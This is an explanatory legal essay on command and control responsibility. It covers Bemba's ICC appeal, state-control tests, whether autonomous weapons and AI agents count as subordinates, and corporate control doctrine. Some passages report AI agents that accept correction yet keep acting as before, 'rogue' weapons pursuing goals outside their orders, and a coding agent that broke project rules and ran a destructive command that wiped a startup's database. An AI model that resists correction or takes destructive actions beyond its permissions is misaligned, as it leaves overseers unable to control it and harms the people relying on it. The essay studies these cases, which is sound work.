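One practical reason for a lower standard of causation is that nobody can say with confidence what hundreds of soldiers would have done under a better commander. The duty to punish creates another difficulty, since failing to punish a crime cannot have caused that crime. It can encourage the next one, so the increased-risk approach works reasonably well for a series of crimes. For a single crime that the commander discovers only afterwards, it is hard to see how any causal requirement could be met.

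### The conviction and acquittal of Bemba

Bemba led the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC), a rebel movement in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president fight a rebellion. Some of the troops murdered, raped and pillaged before they left in March 2003.

In March 2016 the trial judges convicted Bemba as a person effectively acting as a military commander, and they later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. They found that he controlled the MLC's money, had the main disciplinary authority over the troops and could order them home. They also found that he kept effective control even though the troops cooperated with the local army.

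Bemba had also responded to reports of crimes by setting up inquiries, addressing his troops, having some soldiers court-martialled and writing to the United Nations representative in the country. The judges thought these measures inadequate and mainly intended to protect the MLC's image. One commission looked only at pillaging and apparently interviewed no soldiers. During another mission, armed MLC soldiers walked among the people being interviewed. The judges listed things Bemba could have done instead, including proper training, genuine investigations, dismissals and moving troops away from civilians. He had also considered withdrawing his troops in November 2002, four months before he did so.

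The Appeals Chamber reversed the conviction in June 2018 by three votes to two. The majority thought the charges covered only one murder, the rape of twenty people and five acts of pillaging. It acquitted him of these crimes because it found serious errors in the trial judges' conclusion that he had not taken all necessary and reasonable measures. It did not decide that he lacked effective control.

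The majority in ICC (2018) held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure. He may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each measure, including its effect on military operations, and choose the least disruptive one that can reasonably be expected to work. The judges warned against evaluating his choices "with the benefit of hindsight". A court must identify specific measures that were available to him at the time and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken, not just list the crimes alongside things he might have done.

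The accused must also have a chance to respond to each measure he allegedly failed to take. Nobody told Bemba before the trial that he would be faulted for not moving his troops away from civilians. He said on appeal that, with notice, he would have argued that moving them was impossible or would have exposed them to friendly fire.

The majority also thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to Bemba's position as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. His investigators depended partly on the local authorities, and one witness said that local members of an inquiry could help the Congolese with addresses, the language and contact with residents. The majority accepted that investigation was still possible, but said the trial judges should have considered what was realistic. It also said that Bemba did not take part in the inquiries and was not responsible for their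 results. A court could blame him for a poor inquiry only if it established that the defects were serious, that he knew about them and that he had the power and authority to correct them.

### The dissent and the critics

Judges Monageng and Hofmański would have upheld Bemba's conviction. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), they accused the majority of accepting his account of his difficulties uncritically and considering only a fraction of the evidence. They said Bemba had not pointed to any investigation that he had attempted and found impossible. They also thought the majority should have asked whether, taking the inquiries into account, he had done everything necessary and reasonable, rather than whether he had caused the inquiries' defects.

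The dissenters also objected to the standard of review. The majority would overturn any factual finding that it could reasonably doubt, whereas appeal courts normally ask whether a reasonable trial court could have made the finding. The judges therefore disagreed partly about the role of an appeal court, which limits how much can be learned about command responsibility from the acquittal.

The treatment of distance drew particular criticism. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that commanders could use it to avoid their duties, and notes that the trial judges had in fact considered Bemba's location. An expert in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* thought the majority had set the bar "quite low", given that Article 28 requires all necessary measures. A contributor to the ICC Forum, however, welcomed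 the narrower reading as fairer to African commanders who face unusual logistical problems.

Distance affects some measures much more than others. Bemba's distance made it harder for him to find witnesses in a foreign town, but he could still order his troops home while he was in the Congo, and eventually did. A court should therefore consider each measure separately, as the majority's insistence on specific measures seems to require.

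The majority was right that judges can easily invent precautions years later. But it relied on hindsight too when it compared Bemba's response with the number of crimes proved at trial. It said that measures that fail to stop 500 crimes might still be sufficient if the commander is convicted of only 20. A commander has to respond to the reports he receives at the time, without knowing how many of them a prosecutor will be able to prove.

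### Loosely organised forces

Newton and Kuhlman (2010), in *Why Criminal Culpability Should Follow the Critical Path*, argue that the test of effective control is based on outdated ideas about hierarchy. Professional armies have ranks, regular reports and courts martial, but a warlord may train some fighters, send them in a general direction and hear little from them afterwards. If judges look for the signs of control found in a professional army, he may go free because of how he organised his group.

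Newton and Kuhlman illustrate this with two imaginary countries. In Country A, any unit that loses radio contact must stop fighting and retreat until it can reach its commander again. A court there could sensibly treat radio contact as evidence of control. In Country B, the fighters have known one another since birth, and a commander who used his radio in battle would insult them. They obey him out of tribal loyalty and spiritual belief. A court that looked for radio contact and formal discipline would probably acquit Country B's commanders, even though their fighters obey them.

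One proposal is that anyone who organises a fighting force without proper means of making it respect the laws of war should accept the risk of criminal liability for its crimes. This would shift attention from the battle to when the leader recruited and trained his fighters. It would also remove a leader's incentive to keep control loose by not creating a disciplinary system.

Newton and Kuhlman's proposal could lead a court to convict a leader because of his position alone. They reject strict liability and would still require a guilty state of mind, but the prosecution would have less to prove about his power over the people who committed the crimes. The existing test is also more flexible than their example suggests. The ICC's trial judges applied it to the leader of a rebel movement and considered his control of money and troop movements as well as his formal powers. But they also treated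 a weak chain of command as evidence against control, so a leader still gains an advantage by never building a strong one.

### When states control armed groups

"Effective control" has another meaning in the law of state responsibility, where courts use it to decide whether an armed group's acts count as those of a state that supports it. If they do, the state may owe reparations, but no one goes to prison as a result.

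The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, adopted a demanding test of control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped choose their targets. The court held that this support did not make the contras' crimes acts of the United States. For that, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the contras committed the crimes. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including laying mines in Nicaraguan ports.

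In *Tadić* (1999), the ICTY's appeal judges preferred a broader test. They had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia. For an organised armed group, they required only "overall control" by the state. Supplying money and weapons is not enough to meet this test. The state must help plan or coordinate the group's general military activity, but it need not direct individual operations. For private individuals and unorganised groups, the judges still required specific instructions or later approval from the state.

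In the Čelebići appeal, the ICTY used overall control to decide whether the conflict was international, and effective control to decide whether Delalić was the guards' superior. Effective control here meant the ability to prevent or punish crimes.

In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the ICJ accepted that overall control might be suitable for classifying a conflict but considered it too broad for attributing crimes to a state. Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serb forces that murdered more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, but the court found no proof that Serbia had directed or controlled that operation, so it did not attribute the genocide to Serbia. It did find that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent genocide, because Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders and did not use it, although influence of this kind had been too weak to make Delalić a superior.

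The choice of test matters most when someone sets a goal and leaves the steps to others. Suppose a government arms a militia, helps plan its campaign and asks it to capture a town by Friday. The militia chooses its own route and shoots its prisoners on the way. Under *Tadić*, the killings are probably the government's acts, because it helped an organised group plan its campaign. Under *Nicaragua*, they are the government's acts only if it controlled the operation in which the militia killed the prisoners. Setting the goal is not enough for this test, but the government need not have ordered the shooting.

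Suppose a general gives his own officers the same goal and lets them decide how to achieve it. Miller explains that a commander's duties depend on his control over the whole operation, not over each shot. The general is therefore responsible if he knew or should have known about the killings, could have prevented or punished them, and failed to do so. An adviser who suggested the goal but had no power over the soldiers would not be responsible as their superior.

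## Whether an AI agent can count as a subordinate

A general might leave the details of an attack to an autonomous weapon instead of his officers. Such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. Some lawyers would treat it as the general's subordinate, so that command responsibility covers what it does. Others reply that a weapon is equipment, and that a commander does not command equipment. Most of this debate concerns war, but the same question arises for AI agents in general.

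### The argument for extending the doctrine

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue that software that chooses its own targets inside an enemy's computer networks can count as a commander's subordinate. The commander decides when to launch the weapon, what it is for and when to withdraw it. Soldiers also make many decisions on their own, but they are still subordinates because they work within a system of orders, training and supervision. Buchan and Tsagourias think the weapon belongs to the same system, although the commander controls it by technical means.

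The commander can also restrict the weapon to certain targets, networks and times, watch it work, change its instructions or switch it off. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that a commander with these powers has effective control.

A commander can also learn how the weapon is likely to fail. It may have mistaken a civilian network for a military one in an exercise, or a security company may have reported a defect. A commander who ignores such warnings should have known what would happen, and Buchan and Tsagourias would not accept his failure to understand the technology as an excuse.

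The last premise is that nobody would otherwise be legally responsible for the harm. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and a commander who sends an adaptable weapon into a changing environment may have neither. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) defends this premise against the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who compares the mistakes of autonomous weapons with human ones and thinks other writers overstate the accountability gap. Heller has a point, because a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter normally commits no war crime either. The premise is stronger when someone could have prevented a series of errors but had no legal reason to try.

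### Lavender and Gospel

The phrase "digital subordinates" comes from *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026), whose case study is the Israeli military's use of two AI systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites to bomb. Lavender scores Palestinians from 1 to 100 on their similarity to Hamas operatives and marks those above a threshold as targets. According to press reports cited in the paper, Lavender initially flagged as many as 37,000 men and was wrong about up to a tenth of its targets. Analysts often spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male.

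Scharf and Bazzy adapt a commander's traditional duties to such systems. Training a subordinate becomes designing, testing and updating the software. Preventing crimes requires the ability to monitor and override it. Discipline applies to the humans responsible, after investigators have examined the system's records.

The case study supports the concern about superficial review better than it supports the new category. Lavender and Gospel only make recommendations, which humans then approve. The analysts are already subordinates in the ordinary sense, and a commander who tells them to approve targets in twenty seconds is supervising people badly. In another example, an AI tool estimated the location of a Hamas commander from his phone calls. Officers approved a strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed more than 125 civilians. A court could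 judge those officers on what they knew.

Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers and procurement officers as commanders, because they shape what the system does. This is hard to reconcile with Delalić's acquittal, because influence alone is not effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat a programmer as a commander only in exceptional circumstances, for example if he determines how the weapon will behave in each situation and the officer using it relies on his choices without question. They exclude manufacturers altogether.

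Some writers would go further and allow convictions without proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy reject this strict liability because convictions for the gravest crimes have traditionally required moral fault. Supporters of strict liability rely on an ICTY doctrine that makes members of a criminal group responsible for one another's foreseeable crimes. Scharf and Bazzy reply that this doctrine requires foreseeability and that the ICC has never applied it. Strict liability would also require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute at a time when states are reluctant to accept new limits. Some experts fear that reopening the treaties could weaken the Geneva Conventions.

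Under their own proposal, judges would adapt the existing rules, so no amendment would be needed. But Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and a defendant would argue that the same caution should apply to the word "subordinate".

### A weapon is no subordinate

In the main reply to the view that AI agents can be subordinates, *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) argues that controlling a tool differs in kind from controlling people. Commanders direct, limit, replace and withdraw all their weapons, including missiles, without calling them subordinates. Several of the ICC's signs of control, such as the power to promote or discipline, make sense only for humans. Military training also relies on soldiers already having common sense and a basic morality.

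Spadaro's most serious objection is that a machine cannot commit the crime for which its commander is supposed to answer. A superior is responsible only if a subordinate has committed a crime or is about to. She thinks the crime must have all its elements, including the mental one, and a machine cannot form criminal intent.

Under this objection, a superior may also avoid responsibility when the subordinate is human. Suppose an operator reasonably trusts an autonomous weapon, and the weapon attacks a school. The operator did not intend to attack civilians, so he may have committed no crime, in which case his superior is not responsible for one either.

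Spadaro also points out that a commander cannot discipline a machine and no prosecutor can charge it. Effective control means the material ability to carry out a superior's duties, which include punishing crimes, so she concludes that a commander does not have effective control over a weapon.

### Three replies

Buchan and Tsagourias answer the objection about intent by reading "crime" as the prohibited act. In their example, a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired may not be guilty, but his commander is still responsible for failing to stop him. A commander must also act before a crime is complete, and need not know which soldier will commit it, so the commander's duty cannot depend on proof of the soldier's state of mind.

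Spadaro replies that mental impairment is an exception for people who can normally form intent, whereas a machine can never form it. Another difficulty is that the act alone often does not show whether there was a crime. A missile strike that kills a family may be a war crime, an accident or a lawful attack on a nearby military target, depending largely on what the attacker knew and intended. If a weapon selects a hospital because it has classified the building as a barracks, its records will look much like evidence of an honest mistake.

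The disagreement depends partly on what a commander is guilty of. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the view of an ICTY trial court that he is responsible for his own failure to act, which makes it less important that a subordinate be guilty. But the ICC treats him as responsible for the crimes themselves, which is the prevailing view according to the commentary Spadaro cites. Her objection is therefore difficult to overcome at the ICC.

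Spadaro's argument about punishment is weaker. The Rome Statute imposes a duty to "repress" crimes, which the trial judges in Bemba's case explained with words such as "subdue" and "restrain". Buchan and Tsagourias think a commander can meet this duty by having a faulty weapon reprogrammed or withdrawn. Spadaro doubts that reprogramming serves the aims of punishment, such as retribution and deterrence. Reprogramming may still prevent the next crime more reliably than a prison sentence, since one correction can apply to every copy of the software. The ICTY also defined effective control as the ability to prevent *or* punish, so a commander who can prevent a machine's acts arguably has enough control without being able to punish it.

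The simplest reply is to charge the commander directly for using the system. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before. Under pressure for results, he deploys it in a city, and it destroys a school. Coco notes that most scholars would look for the human behind the machine. The obstacle is again intent, this time the general's. The ICC generally requires a defendant to have been virtually certain of the result, so knowingly taking a risk is not enough.

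A high error rate complicates this. Suppose a system is wrong about one target in ten, and its errors are independent. The general cannot be virtually certain that any particular strike will hit the wrong person. Over 100 strikes, however, the chance of no error is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, so he can be virtually certain that some strikes will. A court might still hesitate to convict him, because armies have always known that some of their attacks will be mistakes.

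Scharf and Bazzy suggest charging such a general as an accessory, relying on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped a group attack a village. They read the case as allowing some flexibility about intent, while Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, reads it as confirming that recklessness is not enough. But the people Katanga helped meant to commit crimes. If a system makes an error that no human intended, it is unclear what crime the general was an accessory to.

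Reckless deployment therefore convincingly describes what the general did wrong, but it does not fit easily into the Rome Statute. Some other rules are broader. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits "wilfully" attacking civilians, which the Red Cross commentary that Spadaro cites interprets to include recklessness. A national court that applied this standard could convict the general without calling the weapon his subordinate.

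### When correction fails

Effective control is a practical ability, so a commander may lose it if the system stops responding to him. Sahoo (2026) warns in *The Controllability Trap* that an AI agent can formally accept a correction and still behave much as before, and that command responsibility "collapses when orders do not change outcomes".

Buchan and Tsagourias reach a similar conclusion about a "rogue" weapon, meaning one that pursues a goal outside its commander's plans. The commander no longer has effective control over it, so he is not responsible as its commander. They distinguish this from a weapon that departs from its instructions because it has processed information in an unexpected way, which in their view is still carrying out the order. A court might struggle to tell the two apart, because both could attack the same target and neither could produce a reliable explanation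 for the attack.

A supervisor does not escape responsibility merely because an agent ignores her corrections, since she may still be able to stop it. An officer whose troops disobey him can sometimes cut off their ammunition. Similarly, the supervisor of an AI agent can perhaps cancel its passwords or shut down the computer it runs on, even if the agent does not obey her. Failed corrections are evidence that she lacks control, but she can still prevent harm if she can stop the agent in time.

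Sometimes nobody can do even that. Stuxnet, a computer worm, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility by making them spin too fast, while it showed the plant's operators normal readings. The plant's network had no connection to the internet, so whoever released the worm could not contact it afterwards. Stuxnet was not used in an armed conflict, but a commander who released something similar during a war would have a good argument that he had no control over it when it caused harm. Zamani thinks it is nearly impossible to prove effective control over any weapon that needs no human input once activated.

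If a court considers only the moment of the crime, a commander can avoid responsibility by choosing a weapon he cannot recall. A warlord gets a similar advantage from loose organisation.

### Deployment as the fault

One way to remove this advantage is to judge the decision to deploy. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon he has no control over, cannot reliably predict or has not tested. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that people cannot lawfully use a system in a setting where they cannot reliably understand it, however sophisticated it is, and that those who authorise its use remain morally culpable. On this view, a simple, predictable weapon may be better than an advanced but unpredictable one.

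This approach has the advantage of looking at a time when the commander did have control and could have refused to launch the weapon, ordered more tests or chosen another weapon. But using a weapon cannot be wrongful merely because nobody can correct it after launch. Gunners cannot call back artillery shells, yet armies fire them lawfully because gunners have a good idea of where they will land. The fault lies in deploying something that is both unpredictable and impossible to stop, where a mistake would do serious harm.

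A commander may also discover the problem only after deployment. Spadaro says that a first malfunction may not amount to a crime by anyone, but it puts the operator and the superior on notice. If the superior then lets the operator continue, he may be responsible for the crimes that follow, so he may have to suspend the system until it is repaired. This limit on liability is sensible because it gives people a chance to learn from an error nobody expected, though it does little for the victims of the first malfunction.

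Spadaro opposes a general crime of negligence because it could be used to convict anyone nominally in control. A narrower offence would require proof that the defendant had information about the danger and either made the decision to deploy or had the authority to reverse it. International law does not yet contain such an offence. It requires those who plan an attack to take precautions when choosing weapons, but Spadaro explains that a breach makes the state responsible and is not in itself a crime.

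### Supervision outside war

Article 28 of the Rome Statute also applies to civilian superiors, but only for crimes within the ICC's jurisdiction. The American Society of International Law lists these crimes as genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, aggression and offences against the court's own administration of justice. In December 2025 the ICC's prosecutor issued a policy confirming that the Rome Statute applies fully to conduct in cyberspace. But an AI agent that deletes a company's customer records commits none of these crimes, so its supervisor cannot be liable under Article 28.

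A legislature could still borrow the rule's structure and ask whether a supervisor could have prevented the harm, what she knew or should have known, and whether she took reasonable measures. A civil rule like this would avoid much of the dispute about machines, because a duty to supervise carefully can apply to any harm the agent causes. Nobody would have to prove that the agent had a guilty mind or find a way to punish it.

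The legislature would have to choose a standard of knowledge. Under Article 28, civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of a crime or consciously disregarded information about it. There is a case for applying the stricter military standard to AI agents, because software can record everything it does at little cost. But Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander does not gain knowledge from reports that are unintelligible or too large to manage. A company should not be able to prove that its employee knew about a danger by sending her ten thousand lines of records.

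It would also have to decide who counts as the superior. A commander has authority over a whole operation, while an employee at a screen may only be able to pause the system. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control among developers, commanders and operators, and concludes that operators have the least in some ways. The limits a commander sets on a mission can matter more than a last-minute intervention. In a business, the closest equivalent to the commander is usually the manager who decides what the agents may do and how many people will watch them.

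### The two test cases

PocketOS could do something to prevent its loss, but mainly before the agent started. The agent broke the project's rules, but under Buchan and Tsagourias's approach this would not end PocketOS's control, because the agent was still trying to complete its task.

PocketOS's knowledge is harder to establish. If Crane is right that the company did not know what the token could do, it did not consciously disregard the danger. Under the stricter standard, it arguably should have checked which credentials the agent could find. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* criticises PocketOS for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of confining it to a test environment. That is slightly unfair if Crane's account is correct, since the agent's task was in the staging environment. But an instruction not to run destructive commands was a weak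 precaution when the agent could still run them. PocketOS would have much less excuse if it gave another agent the same access after the deletion.

The employee with forty agents has more direct control, because the harmful action waited for her approval. If she read a request that plainly described the harm and approved it anyway, she would be responsible even under the lenient standard. If she approved it without reading it, she resembles the commander with a report on his desk and would be liable under the military standard, unless the requests arrived too quickly for her to manage. She had thirty seconds for each request, not much more than the Lavender analysts' twenty. Spadaro mentions a related problem with drone swarms, which become more complex to operate as they grow and place a heavy mental load on the operator.

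The managers who assigned her the work have a weaker defence, because they could have reduced it and could have worked out with simple arithmetic that it was too much. They would be liable under the stricter standard if they never checked. If she had warned them and they changed nothing, they would be liable under the lenient one too. In that case she should have a good defence, provided she paused any agent she could see was about to cause harm.

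## Control of a company

Somebody usually controls the company whose managers gave one employee forty agents to supervise. Company law has several ways to identify the controller. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, imposes duties on a stockholder who can dominate the board. American and British courts sometimes make a parent company pay for harm that its subsidiary caused. American securities law makes people who control a fraudster liable along with the fraudster. These rules define control differently because they have different purposes, and they give controllers different reasons to supervise closely or to avoid supervising.

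### Controlling stockholders in Delaware

A stockholder can normally vote in his own interest, but directors owe fiduciary duties, which require them to put the interests of the company and its stockholders before their own. A stockholder who dominates the directors could still make the company buy his assets at an inflated price, at the other investors' expense. Delaware law therefore imposes fiduciary duties on a controlling stockholder too.

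A person with more than half of the votes has control, whether or not he uses it, because he can replace the directors. Judges disagree about smaller holdings. In *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, Laster (2026), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears these disputes, describes two schools of thought. Followers of the formal school look mainly at votes and ask whether the stockholder has as much power over the board as a majority owner would, including the power to punish directors who resist. They doubt that anyone with less than a third of the votes could have that much power. Followers of the functional school ask who actually controlled what the company did. They consider votes, but also contracts, senior positions, past dealings and how the company negotiated the disputed transaction.

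The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems* (1994) shows how a minority stockholder can dominate a board. Alcatel owned 43.3% of Lynch and had chosen five of Lynch's eleven directors. When the board discussed its managers' contracts, one of the directors Alcatel had chosen told the others, "You have to do what we tell you." They gave in, and the court treated Alcatel as a controlling stockholder.

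Alcatel later offered to buy the rest of Lynch. A committee of independent directors negotiated the price, but Alcatel warned that if the committee refused its final offer, it would make a lower one directly to the stockholders. The committee accepted. Because Alcatel controlled Lynch and was also the buyer, it had to prove that the deal was entirely fair. Approval by an independent committee can shift this burden to the stockholder who is suing, but the court held that the committee must have real power to reject the deal. Alcatel eventually proved that the deal was fair and won the case.

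Elon Musk held only about 21.9% of Tesla's votes when its board approved his 2018 pay plan, which was worth up to $55.8 billion. In *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al*, the head of the Court of Chancery, McCormick (2024), nevertheless found that he controlled Tesla, at least for that transaction. She held that either general control of a company or control of a particular transaction is enough. Musk was Tesla's chief executive, chairman and founder, and he dictated the timetable. The people negotiating for Tesla included a director who regularly went on holiday with Musk's family and a general counsel who had been his divorce lawyer.

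The finding mattered mainly because it put the burden of proof on Musk and the directors. They could have shifted the burden by showing that the stockholders who approved the plan were fully informed, but Tesla had wrongly described key directors to them as independent. The defendants then failed to prove that the plan was fair, and McCormick cancelled it.

The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay plan in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025), because cancelling it could not put him back where he was before six years of work. The justices wrote that they had "varying views" on liability and decided only the remedy, so they neither endorsed nor rejected the finding of control. The stockholder who sued won $1 in damages, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025).

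### The one-third threshold

The Delaware legislature had already changed the test in March 2025, when it added a definition of "controlling stockholder" to section 144 of the state's corporation statute. For the purposes of that section, a person is a controlling stockholder if they hold a majority of the votes in the election of directors or have the right to choose a majority of the board. Anyone else qualifies only if they have at least a third of the votes and the power to manage the business, and the two together give them power equivalent to a majority holder's.

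The last column of this table applies the new definition to some earlier decisions. The holdings, apart from Alcatel's, come from Laster and McCormick.

| Case | Share of votes | Other sources of power | Court's finding | Controlling stockholder under the 2025 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guth v. Loft* (1938) | Probably about 11% | President and chairman | Control | No |
| *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994) | 43.3% | Five of eleven directors | Control | Only if Alcatel had the power to manage Lynch |
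| *Cysive* (2003) | 35% | Founder, chairman and chief executive | Control | Probably |
| *Morton's* (2013) | 27.7% | Two of ten directors | No control | No |
| *Tornetta* (2024) | 21.9% | Founder, chairman and chief executive | Control of the pay plan | No |

Section 144 also makes it easier for controlling stockholders to protect their deals. For most transactions, approval by an independent committee or by the disinterested stockholders now blocks a claim for breach of fiduciary duty. A deal that takes the company private needs both, unless the defendants can show that it was fair. WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to the amendments and their retroactive effect in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, decided on 27 February 2026. According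 to Troutman's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court regarded the amendments as a legitimate use of the legislature's authority that left the Court of Chancery's jurisdiction intact.

Supporters of the change had argued that Delaware's judges were finding control in ever smaller holdings. Pollman and Will (2025) write in *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control* that courts historically looked for a majority or something close to it, and that the idea of control over a single transaction emerged only in recent decades. Laster, who sits on the same court as Will, reads the history the other way. He traces the functional approach back to 1912, when the U.S. Supreme Court found that the Union Pacific railroad controlled another company by holding 37.5%, later 46%, of that company's stock. He dates the main elements of the formal approach to 2006.

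Laster also examines statutes on securities, banking, insurance and foreign investment, and finds that all of them define control functionally. This is good evidence that the functional approach is not unusual, but weaker evidence that Delaware should use it to decide who owes fiduciary duties, because a legislature may want a broad definition when a statute only requires disclosure. Laster accepts that some of the statutes are probably meant to be broad. He leaves out federal tax law, which requires 80% ownership before companies can file a consolidated return, because its purpose is to protect revenue.

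A threshold is practical because investors can know in advance whether they owe duties, and judges can dismiss weak claims without a trial. But it misses anyone who dominates a company with fewer votes. Aggarwal and Eldar (2026) argue in *Disproportionate Influence* that activist hedge funds and founders who run their companies increasingly do this, the funds with less than a tenth of the shares.

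### A parent's liability for its subsidiary

A parent company that owns all of a subsidiary controls it under any Delaware test, but is not ordinarily liable to people the subsidiary injures, because the two companies are separate legal persons. This protection encourages investment, since investors can lose no more than they put in. Courts make an exception when an owner abuses the separation, for instance to commit fraud. Otherwise, a claimant has to show that the parent itself did something wrong.

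In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. government wanted a parent company to help pay for cleaning up a polluted chemical plant in Michigan that a subsidiary had owned. Federal law imposed the cost on anyone who had operated the plant. The Supreme Court said the test was whether the parent had managed or directed work at the plant connected with the pollution, such as the disposal of waste. The lower court had instead examined how closely the parent controlled the subsidiary, which the Supreme Court said was the wrong relationship to examine.

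Many parent companies share directors with their subsidiaries. The court presumed that these directors act for the subsidiary when they make decisions about it, so their presence does not prove that the parent ran the plant. But one of the parent's managers had played a prominent part in the subsidiary's environmental affairs without holding any position there. The court sent the case back for the lower court to examine his role.

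British courts ask a similar question under the law of negligence. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), more than 1,800 Zambian villagers sued Vedanta, a company based in Britain, over pollution from a copper mine owned by its Zambian subsidiary. The UK Supreme Court held that a parent company may owe a duty of care to people living near its subsidiary's operations if it takes over, controls, supervises or advises on their management. Owning the subsidiary gives the parent the opportunity to do so but does not oblige it to. The court added that a parent may also owe a duty if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it does not.

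In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), which concerned oil spills from pipelines in Nigeria, the UK Supreme Court said that "control of a company and de facto management of part of its activities" are different things. All parent companies control their subsidiaries in some sense, so a judge has to look at who managed the pipelines. In both cases the court allowed the claimants to sue in England because they had an arguable case against the parent, but it did not find either parent liable.

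### The incentive to supervise less

Under these decisions, a cautious parent that sends engineers to check a subsidiary's pipelines may acquire a duty to the people who live nearby, so it is legally safer to collect the profits and stay away. *Bestfoods* lets a parent monitor the subsidiary's performance, supervise its finances and set general policies without becoming the operator of a plant, but a parent could do all of this without learning that a tank is leaking.

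Parents have other reasons to supervise. An accident can destroy the subsidiary's value and damage the whole group's reputation, and a parent that supervises well may be liable for fewer accidents. Under *Vedanta*, a parent also takes a risk if it advertises supervision and then fails to provide it, although it can avoid that risk by saying less. The incentive not to supervise is therefore real but probably not decisive for most companies. It should be strongest where the victims are strangers and an accident would do the parent little other harm.

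France has dealt with the problem by making control enough to create a duty. Since 2017 its largest companies have had to publish and carry out plans to prevent serious harm to people and the environment. The plans must cover harm by the subsidiaries a company controls, even those it leaves to run themselves.

For AI agents, the incentive would affect the deployer most. An AI agent is not a separate legal person, so a company that uses one cannot avoid liability through it as a parent company can through a subsidiary. But a deployer is legally separate from the customers it serves. If it offers to watch for dangerous commands and block them, then by analogy with *Vedanta* it has begun to supervise, and it may owe a duty to people injured by a command it misses. A competitor that sells the same agent without monitoring it would have a better argument that it owes them no duty. A court or legislature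 that wants deployers to monitor their agents should not make monitoring the trigger for liability.

### Control persons in securities law

By contrast, Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 makes a controller liable because of its control, and good supervision can be its defence. Congress was worried about people who broke the law through "dummies", who held a position in name but followed someone else's orders. According to Laster, one congressman said the Act was meant to "catch the man who stands behind the scenes".

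Under section 20(a), anyone who controls a person who has broken the Act is liable jointly with that person and to the same extent. A cheated investor can therefore sue a brokerage as well as its dishonest salesman, who may have spent the money. Congress deliberately did not define control. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the Act, has defined it since 1948 as the power to direct a person's "management and policies", through votes, a contract or in any other way. The controller need not own any shares.

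The controller escapes liability if it acted in good faith and did not directly or indirectly induce the violation. Federal appeals courts disagree about what the investor must prove first. The courts based in New York and Philadelphia require the investor to show that the controller was in some meaningful sense a culpable participant in the fraud. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, the investor only has to prove control, and the controller must then prove its good faith.

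The Ninth Circuit took this position in *Hollinger v. Titan Capital* (1990). A salesman registered with a brokerage stole money that clients had given him to invest. The brokerage argued that its contract described him as independent. The court held that the brokerage controlled him anyway, because he needed its registration to sell securities and the law required it to supervise him. To prove good faith, the brokerage would have to show that it had maintained and enforced a reasonable system of supervision.

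The disagreement affects the incentive to supervise. If the investor must prove culpable participation, a brokerage that never checks its salesmen's accounts may escape liability, although some judges treat reckless inaction as enough. If the brokerage must prove that it supervised properly, the same neglect leaves it without a defence. The Ninth Circuit's reading fits the wording of section 20(a) better, since the statute makes good faith an exception to liability. The opposing courts can reply that Congress did not want to make an honest controller liable for every violation by its employees.

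Section 20(a) makes a controller liable only if the person it controls is liable. This would leave a gap for AI agents, which cannot be liable for anything. Spadaro objects to treating a weapon as a subordinate for the same reason. A legislature borrowing section 20(a) would have to make the controller liable for harm the agent causes, whether or not anyone else has broken the law.

### Divided control at Anthropic

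A company can have more than one controller, as Anthropic's planned public share sale illustrates. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's filing of 26 October 2026 creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live* that a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes. That majority covers general stockholder matters, but a separate trust elects most of the directors.

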